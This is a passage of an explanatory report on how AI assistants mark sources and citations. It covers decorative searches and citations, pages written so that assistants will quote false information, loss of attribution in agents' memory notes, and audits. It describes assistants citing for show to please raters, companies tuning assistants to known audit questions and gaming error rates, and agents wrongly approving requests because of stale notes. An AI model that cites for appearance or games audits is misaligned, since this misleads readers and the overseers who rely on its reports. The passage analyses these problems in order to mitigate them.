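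*Proof-of-Use* addresses this problem by rewarding the agent for using what it retrieves instead of for searching. Software gives each retrieved passage an identifier, and the agent must say whether the passages helped and cite the ones that did. The training also alters the cited evidence to see whether the agent's judgement changes, much like the editing test in the previous section.

Companies have reasons to keep decorative searches and citations. Extra citations seem to win votes, and a product that looks well researched is easier to sell. Nothing published so far appears to show a company adding citations that it knew to be worthless. But a company could add them unknowingly if it kept whichever version users liked best and never checked the links, while a rival that cited less, but more accurately, lost customers.

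### Pages written for AI to cite

Publishers can mislead readers even when every mark is true. Suppose a ticket seller puts up a page with the wrong Sunday hours for a museum, worded so that an assistant will find and quote it. The assistant searches, reads the page, repeats the hours and links to the exact line. The log is accurate, and the page supports the claim and did influence the answer, but the reader still gets the wrong hours.

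Publishers already write pages to rank well in search engines, and website scores like ora's give them a reason to write for AI agents too. Most of this work is harmless, such as a museum making its hours easy for assistants to find. But the audit of live answers described earlier found assistants citing propaganda sites about the war in Ukraine.

Zhang and colleagues list several ways their own score could fail. A site can pass for a more reputable one, publishers can inflate the apparent support for a claim, and vague claims can get through the matching step. They suggest stricter checks on site names, a limit on how much any one site can contribute, and a search for duplicated evidence. Checking for duplicates matters a lot for any mark that counts pages, because five copies of the ticket seller's page are no better evidence than one.

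User approval may make this worse. In *Search Arena*, people tended to prefer answers that cited community platforms and social media and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad or too old for the question, which is a fair complaint. But anyone can post on social media, so an assistant that learned this preference would be easier for publishers to influence.

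### Readers who look only for the mark

Marks also lose value when readers stop checking them. Zhang and colleagues worry that people will go from reading the text to "scanning for the green bar". One participant in their study said of a passage with a count of verified claims, "I was more inclined to believe that". The count was accurate, so believing it was sensible.

But reliable marks give readers good reason to check less, which lowers *q*. If 10% of readers check a new mark and half of those would notice a false one, the share caught is 5%, which is right at the threshold. If only 4% of readers still check after a year, the share caught drops to 2%, and false marks become worthwhile again. Reader vigilance alone therefore can't protect marks for long.

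Zhang and colleagues suggest occasionally making readers check something by hand. Bailey wants "light friction", such as a short prompt with an alternative view, except on subjects like vaccine safety, where the appearance of balance would mislead. Friction might keep *q* from falling, but it takes time from every reader, including those whose answers are right.

### How a guess turns into a fact

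A source mark can be accurate when the assistant makes it but lost before someone relies on the claim. If a user copies the museum answer into an email, a grey underline that means "memory" will probably disappear. Stating the source in words works better because the words are copied too, but they may be lost in a summary, where "From memory, the museum was founded in 1887" easily becomes "Founded 1887".

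The same thing happens inside AI agents, which often compress earlier work into notes for later use. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls it factwashing when a rewrite keeps a claim but drops who said it, how sure they were, or when it was true. In a later summary of the results, Kwon reports a loss rate of 55% for notes based on conversational hearsay and 7% for notes based on business email.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how such notes affect an agent's decisions. In one test, a conversation mentioned that an employee, Alice, had become an administrator. She lost that status in a later session that the agent never saw. Two commercial memory products stored the promotion as a plain fact, and an agent using their notes wrongly approved 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the correction came up in the same conversation, the agent wrongly approved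 none. The tests were small and artificial, with 16 requests for each result.

Kwon also varied how the note was worded, across five models.

| Wording of the false note | Requests wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

Attribution alone had little effect on four of the five models, though doubt had a large one. "Reportedly", about the closest English has to an evidential, had little effect on most of them. In Jhang's experiment, "Someone said that" made models move their estimates a few points less, but that may not be enough to turn a yes into a no. A source mark without a confidence mark may therefore have very little effect when the next reader is another AI.

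The format of a note affects what survives compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the source and certainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed aside, and had a model compress them. Here are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it had to fit eight notes into 25 words.

| After compression | Labelled fields | Bracketed aside |
|---|---|---|
| Claim kept, with its source or doubt | 44% | 21% |
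| Claim kept as a bare fact | 11% | 28% |
| Claim dropped | 45% | 52% |

Adding words to the aside didn't help. Kwon compares the fields to compulsory evidentials. The fields worked less well when sources disagreed, because one field had to hold two attributions. (The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

*When Interpretations Persist* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in an assistant that watches video and tracks where a person is looking. When all the earlier answers it drew on were wrong, they made 7.3% of its later answers wrong too. Rewriting the earlier answers as fluent interpretations raised that to 13.7%. Notes that separated what the assistant had observed, what it had inferred and what was uncertain lowered it to 6.0%. When the earlier answers were right, these notes kept most of the benefit of fluent ones.

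Software can also attach the label, so that it doesn't depend on the model's wording. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods of writing notes with each of seven models. They looked at claims that came from someone other than the user, such as a third party's report of where the user lives. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the notes made some of these claims look as if the user had stated or approved them. The other combination avoided this by storing none of the claims. When software kept a label based on who had written the original message, the share of later actions that the source didn't justify fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

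Merged notes need their own rule. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) gives a merged note the lowest trust level among its parts and keeps all their sources. If a note combined the museum's founding year, recalled from memory, with its closing time, which was looked up, the whole note would count as unverified, including the closing time. This is safe but imprecise, so it would be better to keep the two facts in separate notes.

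### Raising the cost of a false mark

Each of the main remedies makes one kind of false mark harder and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software sets marks from the search log | Claiming a search that never happened | Searches for show |
| Links to exact passages | Citing a page that doesn't support the claim | Pages written to be cited |
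| Random outside audits | False marking on a large scale | Claims that auditors can't check |
| Published error rates for each mark | Passing off a weak mark as a strong one | Marking only the easy claims |

Software-set marks and exact passages are the natural place to start, because a company can add both on its own. When software sets the marks, their wording no longer depends on the model, which training may have pushed towards whatever raters like. Showing the exact passage raises *q*, because readers can quickly spot a mismatch. It also helps raters. Hou and colleagues recommend giving human raters clear rules for judging citations and tools that bring up the key passages, and giving AI judges access to the sources.

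Audits affect both sides of the signalling condition. Bailey calls for independent audits with public error rates, and for consequences when a system is confidently wrong. A random sample of 400 marks would be enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. Deterring false marks is harder. If auditors check one mark in 1,000, the penalty for each false mark they find has to exceed 1,000 times what the company gained from it. The sample should come from real conversations, since a company could tune its assistant to a known list of test questions. The company would also have to save each page as the assistant saw it, because the museum may have changed its hours since.

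When auditors use AI to check citations, people should recheck some of its verdicts throughout the run. Naboulsi's software classified 31,980 citations in one long run, and the share it flagged as invented rose from 37% to about 50% partway through, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi couldn't establish why. A company audited later in such a run would have looked much worse through no fault of its own.

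Error rates should be reported separately for each mark and each assistant, because a "from memory" mark can be far more reliable on one assistant than on another. Companies can also game these rates. Suppose an assistant marks 1,000 claims and 50 of the marks are false, a rate of 5%. If the company removes the marks from the 200 most doubtful claims, 40 of which had false marks, the rate falls to 1.25% even though no answer has improved. Publishing the share of claims that carry a mark would expose this.

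For important decisions, a second source may help more than any of these. In Kwon's test with Alice, agents that could also consult a staff directory made no wrong approvals and still approved legitimate requests. Unlike real directories, the one in that experiment was always right.

### Claims with little documentation

All of these remedies favour claims that someone has written down online. A volunteer may be the only person who knows when a small museum was founded, and a correct account from an oral tradition may not be online. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to their own score, saying it would probably disadvantage Indigenous knowledge, oral histories and languages with few online texts, as well as breaking news and new scientific hypotheses.

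A true claim may also go unverified because the checker couldn't open the page, for instance when it is behind a paywall. Naboulsi's software reached no verdict on 188 of 6,852 citations in one set, and in about a quarter of those cases it reported that a website had refused access. It failed to reach a verdict more often on medical citations than on other scientific ones.

Zhang and colleagues reply that designers should use such a score only to check claims against what is already online, never as a general measure of truth. They also suggest using dates to distinguish claims too new to have much support from made-up ones. That is reasonable, but it works only if readers remember the restriction when they see a green bar.

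A better reply is that the objection applies mainly to marks that count supporting pages. A mark that names one source, such as "a volunteer at the museum, quoted in the local paper", is useful without any others. Specific wording can help where the objection still applies. An assistant can say "I found no page that gives this date", "the pages disagree" or "I couldn't open the page", whereas a single "unverified" label hides which of these is true. Audits should also distinguish these cases. If an auditor counts every claim without a supporting page as an error, companies will have a reason to train their assistants to stop mentioning such claims.
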